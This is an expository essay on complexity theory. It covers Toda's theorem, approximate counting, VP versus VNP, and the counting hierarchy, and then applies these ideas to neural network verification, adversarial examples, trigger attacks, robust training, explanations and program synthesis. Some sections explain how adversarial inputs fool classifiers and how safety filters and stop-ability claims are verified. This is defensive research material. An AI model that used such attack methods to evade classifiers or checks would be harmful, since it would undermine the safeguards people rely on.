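A 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has determinant ad − bc and permanent ad + bc. For a larger square matrix, take every way to pick one entry from each row and column, and multiply the picked entries. The permanent is the sum of all these products, and the determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of them. If rows are workers, columns are jobs, and an entry is 1 when the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent counts the ways to give each worker a different job they can do.

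| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Worker B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Worker C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Workers A, B and C can take jobs (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) or (3, 1, 2), respectively, so the permanent is 3. The determinant is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Fast algorithms can find one such assignment or show that none exists, but Valiant proved that counting all such assignments is #P-complete. The usual fast method for determinants subtracts multiples of one row from another, which leaves the determinant unchanged but can change the permanent.

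### Isolating one solution

The first step of Toda's proof turns "is there a solution?" into "is the number of solutions odd?". These questions have different answers for a formula with two solutions, for example. Valiant and Vijay Vazirani had found a way to eliminate solutions until exactly one is left.

Their method adds random parity constraints. Each constraint requires the number of 1s among a randomly chosen set of bits to be even or odd, with a coin toss deciding which. On average, a constraint keeps half of the solutions. For example, "x differs from y" has the solutions 01 and 10, and there are eight possible constraints on two bits. Four keep exactly one solution, two keep both and two keep neither.

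Suppose there are N solutions of m bits each. The best number of constraints j makes 2ʲ two to four times as large as N. Since N is unknown, the algorithm picks j at random between 1 and m + 1. In the version used by Fortnow (2026), in *Almost-⊕P = BP·⊕P and a Random-Oracle Proof of Toda's Theorem*, exactly one solution survives with probability at least

1/(8(m + 1)).

To see why, suppose that p = N/2ʲ is between 1/4 and 1/2. Each solution survives with probability 2⁻ʲ, and any two both survive with probability 4⁻ʲ. The chance that exactly one survives is therefore at least p − p², which is at least 3/16. The algorithm picks such a j with probability at least 1/(m + 1).

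For m = 100 the bound is 1/808 per attempt. The chance that 16,160 attempts all fail is at most e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. No attempt can create a solution if the formula has none.

### Replacing quantifiers by parity

The next step combines all the attempts into one count. If N₁, …, Nₜ solutions survive in the t attempts, then

1 + (1 + N₁)(1 + N₂)…(1 + Nₜ)

is odd exactly when at least one Nᵢ is odd. This number is itself the number of solutions of a formula. Joining two formulas with separate variables by AND multiplies their counts, and a switch variable that chooses between two formulas adds them. Adding a single dummy solution swaps odd and even, which takes care of negation and therefore of "for every".

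For a claim of the form ∃u ∀v V(x, u, v) = 1, the proof replaces the inner quantifier first. This gives each u a count N(u) that is odd, with high probability, exactly when V(x, u, v) = 1 for every v. The claim is now that some u has an odd count. The proof then applies random constraints to reduce the number of such u, and uses the parity of the number that remain. This parity is the same as that of the sum of N(u) over all u that meet the constraints, because even counts do not affect parity. A single count of pairs therefore replaces both quantifiers.

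The same inner random bits have to work for every u. If u and v have 100 bits each, about 62,000 attempts keep the chance of an error for even one u below 2⁻¹⁰.

Repeating this for each quantifier turns any claim with a fixed number of blocks into a formula ψᵣ that depends on a random string r. For most r, ψᵣ has an odd number of solutions if the claim is true and an even number if it is false.

### One count instead of random bits

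To get rid of the randomness, Toda counts the strings r for which ψᵣ has an odd number of solutions. Adding up the solutions over all r would reveal only whether there is an odd or even number of such strings. The proof therefore replaces each count N by

g(N) = 4N³ + 3N⁴.

If N is even, g(N) is a multiple of 4. If N is odd, g(N) is one less than a multiple of 4. Applying g again gives the same pattern for 16, then for 256, and the modulus squares each time. Here is an example with two random bits:

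| r | N | g(N) | Remainder of g(g(N)) after division by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 3 | 351 | 15 |
| 01 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| 10 | 2 | 80 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 7 | 15 |

The remainders add up to 45, which is 3 less than a multiple of 16, so three of the four strings give an odd count. With 1,000 random bits, ten rounds produce the modulus 2¹⁰²⁴, which is larger than the number of strings. Each round multiplies the length of the formula by a constant, and the number of rounds grows logarithmically with the number of random bits, so the formula's length stays polynomial.

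We can treat the bits of r as extra variables in the formula, so a single count gives the total over all r. A polynomial-time algorithm with one query to a #P oracle can therefore decide any claim in PH, and a polynomial-time algorithm for the permanent would collapse the hierarchy to P.

In October 2026, Fortnow reported an alternative proof of the part that turns quantifiers into parity. Every machine in this proof looks up its coin tosses in a random oracle. At each level, the random constraints come from oracle strings too long for that level's checker to query, so they are independent of the solutions. With probability 1, only finitely many inputs then get wrong answers, and a finite table can correct them.

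The last step of the proof is to replace the exponentially long oracle with a short random seed. This is hard because the parity of exponentially many runs can depend on the entire oracle. A 2026 theorem of Eshan Chattopadhyay and colleagues on polynomials over the numbers 0 and 1 made it possible. For a machine that runs for T steps, a seed of about T⁹ bits is enough. Fortnow, who had Claude write up the details, points out that the argument uses a deep theorem to prove a result that already has an elementary proof. Its advantage is that it doesn't have to move random bits from one level to another.

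### Approximate counting

Toda's last step depends on the lowest digits of a very large number. An estimate to within 1% gives only the leading digits, which are much easier to find. Stockmeyer showed in 1983 that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle can estimate the number of solutions to within any fixed percentage.

Random parity constraints act as a hash function here too. With j constraints, about N/2ʲ of the N solutions survive, and the oracle can determine whether any do. The probability that any survive is at most N/2ʲ, and the probability that none survive is at most 2ʲ/N. Over many repetitions, the majority answer is therefore almost certainly "no" if 2ʲ is at least 4N, and "yes" if 2ʲ is at most N/4. At the first j for which the majority answer is "no", 2ʲ is within a factor of 8 of N.

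To improve the estimate, the algorithm joins 210 copies of the formula, each with its own variables. If the original formula has N solutions, the combined formula has N²¹⁰. An estimate of this number within a factor of 8 gives N to within 1%, because the 210th root of 8 is about 1.01.

BPP lies in Σ₂ relative to every oracle, so approximate counting can be done within the third level of the hierarchy. If approximate counting could replace exact counting, the hierarchy would collapse to that level by Toda's theorem.

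### Why some quantum sampling is hard to imitate

Estimates are much more powerful when a sum has both positive and negative terms. Let f be a Boolean function of n bits that is 1 on N strings, and let D = 2ⁿ − 2N, the number of strings with f = 0 minus the number with f = 1. An estimate of D² to within 10% shows whether D is 0. Adding dummy strings shifts D by a known amount, so repeated estimates can determine N exactly.

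A quantum computer can produce an outcome whose probability is such a number. It puts all n-bit strings into an equal superposition, flips the sign of those with f = 1 and applies the Fourier transform used in Forrelation. The outcome 00…0 then has probability (D/2ⁿ)². For n = 3 and N = 3, D is 2 and the probability is 1/16.

Suppose a classical randomised algorithm reproduced the probability of every outcome exactly. Its probability of outputting 00…0 is the share of coin-toss sequences that lead to this output. A fast checker can recognise such a sequence, so Stockmeyer's method can estimate their number. The estimate would give D², and then N, which by Toda's theorem would put the whole hierarchy in its third level. So no such algorithm exists unless the hierarchy collapses.

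The quantum computer cannot count in this way. For n = 100, the outcome's probability can be nonzero but as small as 2⁻¹⁹⁸, so nobody would ever see it. Stockmeyer's method does not apply to the device either, because a quantum measurement has no list of coin tosses that a checker could replay.

Michael Bremner, Richard Jozsa and Dan Shepherd gave a collapse argument of this kind for very simple quantum circuits in 2010. Aaronson and Alex Arkhipov gave one in 2011 for photons in a network of mirrors, where the outcome probabilities come from squared permanents.

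Real devices are noisy, so a fair comparison should allow the classical algorithm a small total error too. All of that error could fall on the one outcome that matters. Aaronson and Arkhipov dealt with this by hiding the outcome at random among many similar ones. But they had to conjecture that estimates are #P-hard for typical random matrices, not just for the worst ones.

### VP and VNP

Valiant also proposed studying the permanent with algebraic circuits, which add and multiply. VP is the class of polynomials with polynomially many variables, polynomial degree and algebraic circuits of polynomial size. VNP contains the sums

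f(x) = Σ g(x, e), over all e in {0, 1}ᵐ,

where g is in VP and m is polynomial. The sum plays the part of the count in #P. The determinant is in VP, and the permanent is complete for VNP except in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0.

Two AI-written proofs from November 2026 established that VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an n×n matrix needs algebraic circuits of size 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), where Ω hides a constant factor. Aaronson gives the exponent in OpenAI's bound as (log n)^(5/4) and the best known upper bound as about 2ⁿ. Both lower bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, but slowly. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithm binary, Anthropic's bound would reach n¹⁰ only at n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

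The result also answers Valiant's question of whether permanents can be rewritten as determinants. For a 2×2 matrix, changing b to −b turns the determinant into the permanent, ad + bc. For an n×n matrix, the size of the determinant's matrix would have to be larger than any polynomial in n. In early October, the *OpenAI Math Collection* still listed a cubic lower bound for permanents and determinants.

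According to Computational Complexity, the Boolean counterpart would be that #P functions have no polynomial-size Boolean circuits of depth proportional to (log n)². The new theorem does not imply this, because an algebraic circuit must compute the permanent as a polynomial, using only additions and multiplications. A Boolean circuit for the permanent of 0-1 matrices can manipulate individual bits and only has to be correct on those matrices.

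The difficulty of computing the permanent depends on the number system. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. In the example with three workers, the permanent was 3 and the determinant was 1, both odd. The parity of the number of job assignments is therefore easy to find, but a fast algorithm for the parity of the number of satisfying assignments would put the whole hierarchy in BPP.

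### The counting hierarchy and the real numbers

PP is the class of majority questions, which ask whether more than half of all candidate strings pass a fast check. Binary search with such questions yields exact counts, so a polynomial-time algorithm can solve the same problems with a PP oracle as with a #P oracle. The counting hierarchy (CH) stacks a fixed number of majority quantifiers, as PH stacks "there is" and "for every". Its first level is PP, and each further level is PP with an oracle for the one before. PH lies within the second level by Toda's theorem, and all of CH lies in PSPACE.

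A 2026 result showed that CH contains many claims about real numbers. The existential theory of the reals, ∃ℝ, is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. A solution can be too long to write out as a certificate. For example, the equations x₁ = 2, x₂ = x₁², …, x₁₀₁ = x₁₀₀² fit on a page, but x₁₀₁ has more than 2¹⁰⁰ binary digits. The usual bounds placed ∃ℝ between NP and PSPACE.

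In February 2026, Andrews, Garg and Schost settled the corresponding problem for complex solutions in *Hilbert's Nullstellensatz is in the Counting Hierarchy*. In June 2026, *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* still listed the real case as open.

OpenAI answered this question in October, when it released a manuscript on existential–universal real sentences. According to Meiburg (2026), in *∃ℝ ⊆ CH*, the manuscript's theorem places real sentences with any constant number of alternating "there is" and "for every" blocks in CH, with ∃ℝ at level 26. Meiburg had obtained a similar proof from ChatGPT a week earlier. That proof places ∃ℝ at level 4 and, for every fixed w, sentences with w alternating blocks at level 9w + 17.

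The Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two shapes are, gives a geometric example with two blocks. It is at most t if, for every point of either shape and every distance d greater than t, the other shape has a point less than d away. In *The Complexity of the Hausdorff Distance*, Jungeblut, Kleist and Miltzow (2023) proved that, for shapes described by polynomial equations and inequalities, deciding whether the distance is at most t is complete for a "for every, there exists" class over the reals. Meiburg's bound with w = 2 puts the problem at level 35.

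For ∃ℝ, the proof at level 4 resembles Valiant and Vazirani's method. It first reduces the question to a finite but exponentially large set of complex points, some real. A test polynomial is negative at the real points that count as solutions and positive at the other real points. Points that are not real come in mirror-image pairs, and the polynomial's values at the two points in each pair multiply to a positive number. The product over all points is therefore negative exactly when the number of solutions is odd. A random hash function isolates one solution, as before.

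The product is far too long to write down, so the proof represents it by its remainders modulo many small numbers. It computes these remainders with majority questions and recovers the sign from them. Since the level grows with w, the theorem does not cover sentences whose number of blocks grows with the input length.

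## Proving that a neural network cannot be fooled

Claims about how a neural network behaves are also sentences about real numbers with a few blocks of quantifiers. The part after the quantifiers is usually quick to check, because it only takes running the network and comparing outputs. Here are five common safety claims:

| Claim | Prefix | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No small perturbation of this input changes the output | ∀ | one perturbation that changes it |
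| One trigger fools the network on every input in a region | ∃∀ | for each trigger, an input on which it fails |
| Some choice of weights resists every attack | ∃∀ | for each choice of weights, an attack that works |
| Every rejected applicant has a change that would reverse the decision | ∀∃ | one rejected applicant for whom every permitted change fails |
| From every reachable state, an operator has an action that stops the system | ∀∃ | one reachable state in which every action fails |

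Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Only the first claim has a refutation that is quick to check. The last two have short refutations, but checking one requires ruling out every permitted change or every action. The second claim is one an attacker would make. Knowing that it is false is little reassurance, because a trigger that fails on some inputs could still work on 99% of them.

A claim can be easier than its quantifier prefix suggests. If applicants can change only their savings, and more savings never lower the score, then the largest permitted change is the best one for everybody, and "there is a change" can be removed from the claim. The claim about stopping has two blocks only if a single action decides the outcome. It can be harder if the system can respond and the operator has to act again, because each further move adds a quantifier, as in a board game.

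### A network with two neurons

In the most common kind of network, a neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The neuron is active if the sum is at least 0 and inactive otherwise. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, call a classifier f locally robust at an input x if

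∀x′ within distance ε of x: f(x′) = f(x).

For images, the distance is often the largest change in any pixel value. The definition compares the network's outputs only with each other, so a network can be robust at x and still give the wrong output for x.

Take an image with two pixels of brightness p and q, and a network with two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(p − q), h₂ = ReLU(q − p), score = 3 − h₁ − h₂.

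The label is "plain" if the score is positive and "edge" otherwise. For p = q = 5 the score is 3. Suppose each pixel may change by up to 1, so that p − q lies between −2 and 2. There are several ways to look for a proof that the label stays the same:

- Bounding each neuron separately is not enough. Each is at most 2, which only shows that the score is at least 3 − 2 − 2 = −1.
- Splitting into cases works. If p ≥ q, then h₂ is 0 and the score is 3 − (p − q), which is at least 1. The case p < q is symmetric.
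- Straight lines work without any splitting. For d between −2 and 2, ReLU(d) is at most d/2 + 1 and ReLU(−d) is at most −d/2 + 1. With d = p − q, the two bounds add up to 2, so the score is at least 1.

If each pixel may change by 2, the image p = 7, q = 3 has the score −1 and is a counterexample.

The cases can also go into an integer program, with a switch z for each neuron that is 0 when the neuron is active and 1 when it is not. For h₁ the conditions are

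p − q = h₁ − s₁, 0 ≤ h₁ ≤ 2(1 − z₁), 0 ≤ s₁ ≤ 2z₁.

If z₁ = 0, then s₁ must be 0 and h₁ equals p − q. If z₁ = 1, then h₁ must be 0. The number 2 bounds the difference between the pixels, and the encoding needs a bound like this for every neuron. The full system also includes the same conditions for h₂ and requires the score to be at most 0. Every solution is then a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the network is robust at that input.

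### Why robustness is coNP-complete

Guy Katz and colleagues published a proof in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether some permitted input leads to a forbidden output. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both halves of the proof and repaired them.

Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is in NP by guessing the input and running the network on it. But inputs are real numbers, and Katz and colleagues did not show that a suitable input would have a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which neurons are active, so the certificate is one bit per neuron. This makes the network linear, and linear programming can then find a suitable input or rule one out in polynomial time. Their approach also fills the gap in the original proof, because a linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution has one of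 polynomial length.

For hardness, the proof builds a formula in 3-SAT out of neurons. NOT x becomes 1 − x, and a clause becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃),

which is 1 if at least one of its literals is 1 and 0 if all three are 0. The output condition is that all clauses equal 1. The difficulty is that the inputs need not be 0 or 1. The clauses (x OR x OR x) and (NOT x OR NOT x OR NOT x) contradict each other, but at x = ½ both have the value 1. Katz and colleagues added neurons that were supposed to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1, but some false solutions remained. The pair of neurons from the two-pixel example can do the job, since ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) equals ½ only at x = 0 and x = 1.

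Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights and constants take only one negative value, one positive value and zero. The problem is in P if the number of ReLU neurons is fixed. A network with 20 of these neurons has about a million activity patterns to try, each with its own linear program.

### What verifiers achieve

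Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how many instances current tools can settle within a time limit. In the regular track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances (94%), proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It propagates straight-line bounds through the network, as in the third method above, and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too weak. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code.

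These are α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the benchmarks:

| Task | Parameters | Input dimensions | Proved | Refuted | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| 3-SAT formulas as networks | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
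| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The VGG-16 network is by far the largest in the table, but some of its 18 instances allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are tiny, but they multiply computed quantities with one another, so they stay nonlinear even when the state of every neuron is fixed. Four tools solved all 100 of the 3-SAT instances, which use the idea of the hardness proof. This does not contradict the proof, since the formulas are random and have at most 100 variables.

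VGG-16 was also the largest network in the previous edition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Large language models have billions of parameters, so proofs of this kind are still far from covering a whole chatbot.

Refutations are more trustworthy than proofs, because the organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. When tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must therefore produce a valid counterexample. Across the regular track, the tool NeuralSAT lost points for 94 wrong or unsupported verdicts, and α,β-CROWN lost points for one. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while no other tool reported more than 123. False proofs are hard to detect on that benchmark, because its creators removed the images they could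 attack successfully. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round their results when they run a network. A counterexample very close to the boundary between two labels can therefore appear or disappear depending on the software version.

### Random tests and chosen inputs

Most developers test their networks instead of verifying them. Suppose a network passes 3,000 tests on inputs drawn at random from some distribution. If its failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of passing them all would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. We can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate on that distribution is below about 0.1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a billion, the network would have to pass about three billion tests without a failure.

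The bound does not apply to an adversary who chooses the input. When each pixel in the two-pixel example can change by up to 1.51, about one in 23,000 random perturbations makes the pixels differ by the 3 or more needed to change the label. There is an 88% chance that 3,000 random tests will find no such perturbation. An attacker can change the label just by making one pixel as bright as possible and the other as dark as possible.

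With thousands of pixels, the region of inputs that fool the network can be far smaller still. Random testing remains useful when failures come from ordinary variation and nobody is deliberately searching for them.

### Attack is in NP, robust training is Σ₂-hard

Marro and Lombardi compared the attacker's task with the defender's, assuming that inputs have a fixed number of bits, as image files do. Under this assumption, finding an adversarial example, meaning a nearby input with a different label, is NP-complete. Deciding whether a network has weights that make it robust at even one input is Σ₂-complete.

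In the first proof, the attacked input is the centre of a cube, where every coordinate is ½, and an attack can change each coordinate by up to ½. Each point of the cube represents an assignment, in which coordinates above ½ count as 1 and the rest as 0. The network outputs 0 at the centre and the truth value of a formula everywhere else, so an attack succeeds exactly when it finds a satisfying assignment.

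In the second proof, some of the formula's variables become weights θ and the rest stay inputs y. The network is robust at the centre for some choice of weights exactly when

∃θ ∀y φ(θ, y) = 0.

This is the same Σ₂ claim that served as the starting point for clique interdiction.

The theorem depends on the input including a rule that restricts which weights are permitted. In the proof, the weights must be 0 or 1. Without any rule, the problem would be trivial because Marro and Lombardi do not require accuracy. A network whose weights are all 0 would qualify, since it gives the same output everywhere and is therefore robust, though useless. The hard instances are also built from formulas, and nobody has shown that training on photographs produces similar ones.

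Marro and Lombardi still see the asymmetry as a reason why researchers keep breaking published defences, such as defensive distillation and several detectors of adversarial examples. It can be only part of the reason, because attackers usually succeed quickly even though their problem is NP-complete. In the paper's experiments, on networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, a pool of seven simple attacks found adversarial examples that were on average 2% to 5% further from the original input than the closest ones. The experiments with an exact solver took about 45,000 core-hours, while a faster version of the attacks ran in about eight hours on one desktop computer.

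Attackers also have advantages unrelated to quantifiers. They can study the finished network and concentrate on one input, while the defender has to protect many inputs without losing much accuracy.

A defence that runs while the network is in use can reverse the asymmetry. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack attacks every incoming input and flags it if the attack succeeds within distance ε. If someone turns x into an adversarial example x′ within that distance, the defence flags x′, because x is also within ε of x′ and has a different label. To evade the defence, an attacker has to make a larger change and find an x′ with the wrong label such that every input within ε of x′ has the same wrong label. This is an ∃∀ problem and is Σ₂-complete, whereas running the defence takes only an NP search.

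The drawback is that the defence also flags legitimate inputs close to a boundary. If the attacker is allowed to make very large changes, finding a suitable x′ is likely to be easy in practice.

### Adversarial training as an approximate search

The standard way to look for robust weights is adversarial training, in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it in 2018. For an input x with correct label y, it aims at

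min over θ of max over x′ near x of L(θ, x′, y),

where the loss L measures how far the output is from the correct label. The minimum corresponds to "there are weights" and the maximum to "for every perturbation". Training alternates between two steps:

1. With the weights held fixed, change the input in small steps that increase the loss, without leaving the permitted distance.
2. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the changed input.

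The first step tests the current weights against one strong attack instead of every attack. Unlike the counterexample loops used in program synthesis, training normally ends without checking that no counterexample remains. The reported loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a better attack may still succeed. Training for robustness also lowers accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, Marro and Lombardi's small networks reached 48% to 56% accuracy with ordinary training and 45% to 51% with adversarial training.

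Certified training uses an upper bound on the worst loss, which can be computed, for example, by bounding each neuron separately. Networks trained this way are easier to verify, but verifiers still leave many cases undecided. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network that labels 85.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. For changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, α,β-CROWN proved the network correct and robust on 60.3% of the images and left another 14.3% undecided after 1,000 seconds each. For changes of up to 8/255, the highest proved share among the six networks was 35.5%.

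### The smallest explanation

Explaining a network's decisions involves the same quantifiers. A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of input features whose values guarantee that decision, whatever the values of the other features. *Hard to Explain* (2024) states the condition for a small sufficient reason to exist: there is a set S of size k such that no assignment to the remaining features changes the output.

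Barceló and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, determined how hard this is for different models:

| Model | Checking a given reason | Finding out whether a small one exists |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (one weighted sum with a threshold) | P | P |
| Decision tree | P | NP-complete |
| Multilayer network | coNP-complete | Σ₂-complete |

Suppose a perceptron approves a loan if 4 × job + 3 × savings + 2 × guarantor + 1 × history is at least 5, where each feature is 0 or 1. An applicant with all four features scores 10. We can find a smallest sufficient reason for the approval by keeping the features with the largest weights until they guarantee at least 5 points. Job alone guarantees only 4, but job and savings guarantee 7, so those two features are enough.

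In a decision tree, choosing the set S is hard because features interact. But S is a certificate, since a checker can go through every leaf still reachable when the features in S are fixed and see whether they all give the same answer. For multilayer networks, that check is itself a "for every" question, over all values of the remaining features. The Σ₂-completeness proof starts from Umans's shortest-implicant problem, since an implicant is a sufficient reason for a formula to be true.

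In the worst case, the problem becomes harder if the explanation only has to work for, say, 95% of the possible values of the other features. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that Stephan Wäldchen and colleagues proved this probabilistic version hard for NP with a PP oracle, even when the model is a simple Boolean formula. By Toda's theorem, that class contains the whole polynomial hierarchy. Checking a given set is harder because the threshold is exact. If an estimate is enough, testing a few thousand random values of the other features gives the share for which the explanation works to within a couple of percentage points.

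Interpretability researchers also look for explanations inside the network. They use "circuit" to mean a part of the network that reproduces some behaviour by itself, not a Boolean circuit. The claim that a small circuit exists has the form "there are k components such that, for every input in a region, these components alone give the same output as the full network", which puts the problem in Σ₂. If a list of test inputs replaces the region, a checker can run all of them, so the problem drops to NP, but the explanation then covers only those inputs.

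Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham showed in 2025 that many versions of circuit discovery are intractable for multilayer networks, and that several remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites their work, pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

### Claims about more than one run

Fairness and similar requirements are hyperproperties, which means they compare several runs of a network. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) points out that the input determines everything that happens in a run, so quantifying over runs amounts to quantifying over inputs. For example, a fairness claim might say that, for every two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, the decision is the same. Both quantifiers are "for every", so this is still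 a coNP claim. A verifier can put two copies of the network side by side and treat them as one network.

Tools are beginning to handle such claims. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) extends the usual case splitting to them, and the 2026 competition introduced a specification format that allows several networks in one claim. One new benchmark contains 50 claims that an ACAS Xu network is monotonic, meaning its output moves in only one direction as an input grows, and four tools refuted all 50.

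Recourse for rejected applicants is a hyperproperty of the form ∀∃. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) defines features as contrastive if changing their values can alter the decision. A single applicant has recourse if some features are contrastive, and requiring this for every applicant adds the outer quantifier. The competition's format does not fit such claims, because a specification there describes a counterexample and the tool searches for values that match it. A counterexample to recourse is an applicant for whom every change fails, so its description would need its own "for every".

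A practical alternative is to fix the response function first, as a rule r that turns each rejected application x into a revised application r(x). The claim then becomes "for every rejected x, the network accepts r(x)", which ordinary verifiers can handle if r is a small network. A proof shows that every rejected applicant has recourse, but a counterexample may only show that r is a bad rule.

Engineers already do this for control systems. One competition benchmark tests whether a system that starts in a safe state stays safe. Each network combines a model of the system with a fixed controller, so the claim no longer contains "there is an action". The systems have two to six state variables, and α,β-CROWN settled all 12 instances, six of them with a proof. A claim that an operator can always stop a system could take the same form, with a fixed stopping procedure in place of the controller,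 though the proof would only be as good as the model of the system.

### "Harmful" has no formal definition

All these methods need a fast program that checks the condition after the quantifiers. Critics object that no such program exists for the claims people care about most. For example, no program can decide whether an answer is harmful, so "no prompt leads to a harmful answer" is not yet a claim that a verifier could prove.

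Some useful claims, such as robustness, monotonicity and the equivalence of two networks, need no definition of harm because they only compare outputs. In other cases, the definition can come from what the data means. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls properties defined this way domain-specific and gives ACAS Xu as the best illustration. Its five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can write down when the network should advise a turn. Neither approach helps with open-ended text.

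For text, developers can use a second, smaller network in place of the missing definition and verify that network. The sentence filters in the competition take this approach for questions about whether a chatbot is human and for medical queries. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies them. For each sentence, the benchmark uses generated variants with the same meaning and defines the smallest box that contains their numbers. The claim is that the filter labels every point in the box correctly.

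A proof then covers all the generated variants, but a paraphrase that nobody generated may lie outside the box. A counterexample may also be a point that no sentence produces, so the 662 refuted claims may not all correspond to sentences that fool the filter. The language model that computes the numbers is also unverified. How much the proof shows about whether an answer is harmful therefore depends on how well the filter and its boxes match human judgement, which only people can assess.

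## Synthesising a program that is right on every input

A verifier takes a finished network or controller and looks for a failure. Program synthesis has to find the program as well. The claim is that there is a program whose output is right on every input:

∃p ∀x C(p, x) = 1,

where p ranges over programs up to some length, x ranges over inputs, and C is a fast test of p on the single input x. This is the Σ₂ form, like robust training or a shortest formula. Solvers still find such programs every day, mostly with a method called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS).

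### A proposer and a checker

CEGIS replaces the two quantifiers by two separate searches and alternates between them:

1. The proposer looks for a program that is right on every input recorded so far.
2. The checker looks for an input on which this program fails. If it finds one, the input joins the record and the loop goes back to step 1. If there is none, the program is right on every input.

The loop can also end in step 1, if no program fits the recorded inputs. Then no program fits all inputs, and the claim is false. Both steps are NP questions, so an ordinary SAT solver can do them.

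Suppose we want whole numbers a and b from 0 to 3 such that

max(x, 3) ≤ ax + b ≤ x + 3 for every x from 0 to 7.

| Proposed (a, b) | Failing input | What this input requires |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | x = 0, because 3 ≤ 0 is false | 3 ≤ b ≤ 3, so b = 3 |
| (0, 3) | x = 7, because 7 ≤ 3 is false | 7 ≤ 7a + 3 ≤ 10, so a = 1 |
| (1, 3) | none | |

There are 16 candidates and 8 inputs, so an exhaustive search could take 128 tests. Here two counterexamples leave a single candidate. The checker still has to cover all eight inputs in the last round, but only for that one candidate. (Adversarial training runs a similar loop and leaves out the last round.)

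Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, describes a system called Sketch that brings this loop to ordinary programming. The programmer writes a program with holes in it, together with a test or a slow but simple reference version, and the synthesiser fills the holes. For example, a well-known trick finds the lowest 0 in a machine word with three operations. A programmer who remembers only the outline can write

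NOT(x + ??) AND (x + ??),

where each ?? stands for an unknown constant and the operations act on all bits at once. For 32-bit words there are 2⁶⁴ pairs of constants and 2³² inputs. In less than a second, Sketch finds the constants 0 and 1. With x = 01010011, NOT x is 10101100 and x + 1 is 01010100, and the only 1 they share is in the position of the lowest 0.

Solar-Lezama also describes the task as a game. A demonic adversary picks the input and tries to make the program fail, while an angelic player fills the holes and tries to prevent this. The angel must choose the constants for the holes before seeing the input.

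### How many counterexamples it takes

Sketch relies on the empirical hypothesis that, for most sketches, a small set of inputs covers all the corner cases. In one sketch of the AES cipher, the synthesiser derived more than 1,024 constants of 32 bits each after trying only 600 candidates, although there are over 2^32,000 ways to choose them. This is possible because an AES block has 128 bits, so the right output for one block can fix up to 128 unknown bits.

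For other claims, each counterexample rules out very few candidates. One example is the false claim that there is a 30-bit string y that differs from every 30-bit string x. Whatever y the proposer picks, the only counterexample is x = y, which rules out only that y. The loop therefore needs 2³⁰ rounds, about a billion, to rule out every candidate.

The teaching dimension, a quantity from learning theory, gives a lower bound on the number of rounds. Each program in a class has a smallest set of examples that fits it and no other program in the class, and the teaching dimension of the class is the size of the largest of these sets. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, prove that the loop needs at least this many counterexamples for an arbitrary program, because the proposer may pick a wrong program as long as it still fits the record. A lucky guess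 can end the loop earlier, and unhelpful counterexamples can make it last much longer.

If a polynomial number of rounds were always enough, a polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle could run the whole loop. Every Σ₂ problem would then be in Δ₂, and the hierarchy would collapse. So unless it does, the hypothesis behind Sketch fails for some families of problems, and we can only learn which ones from experience.

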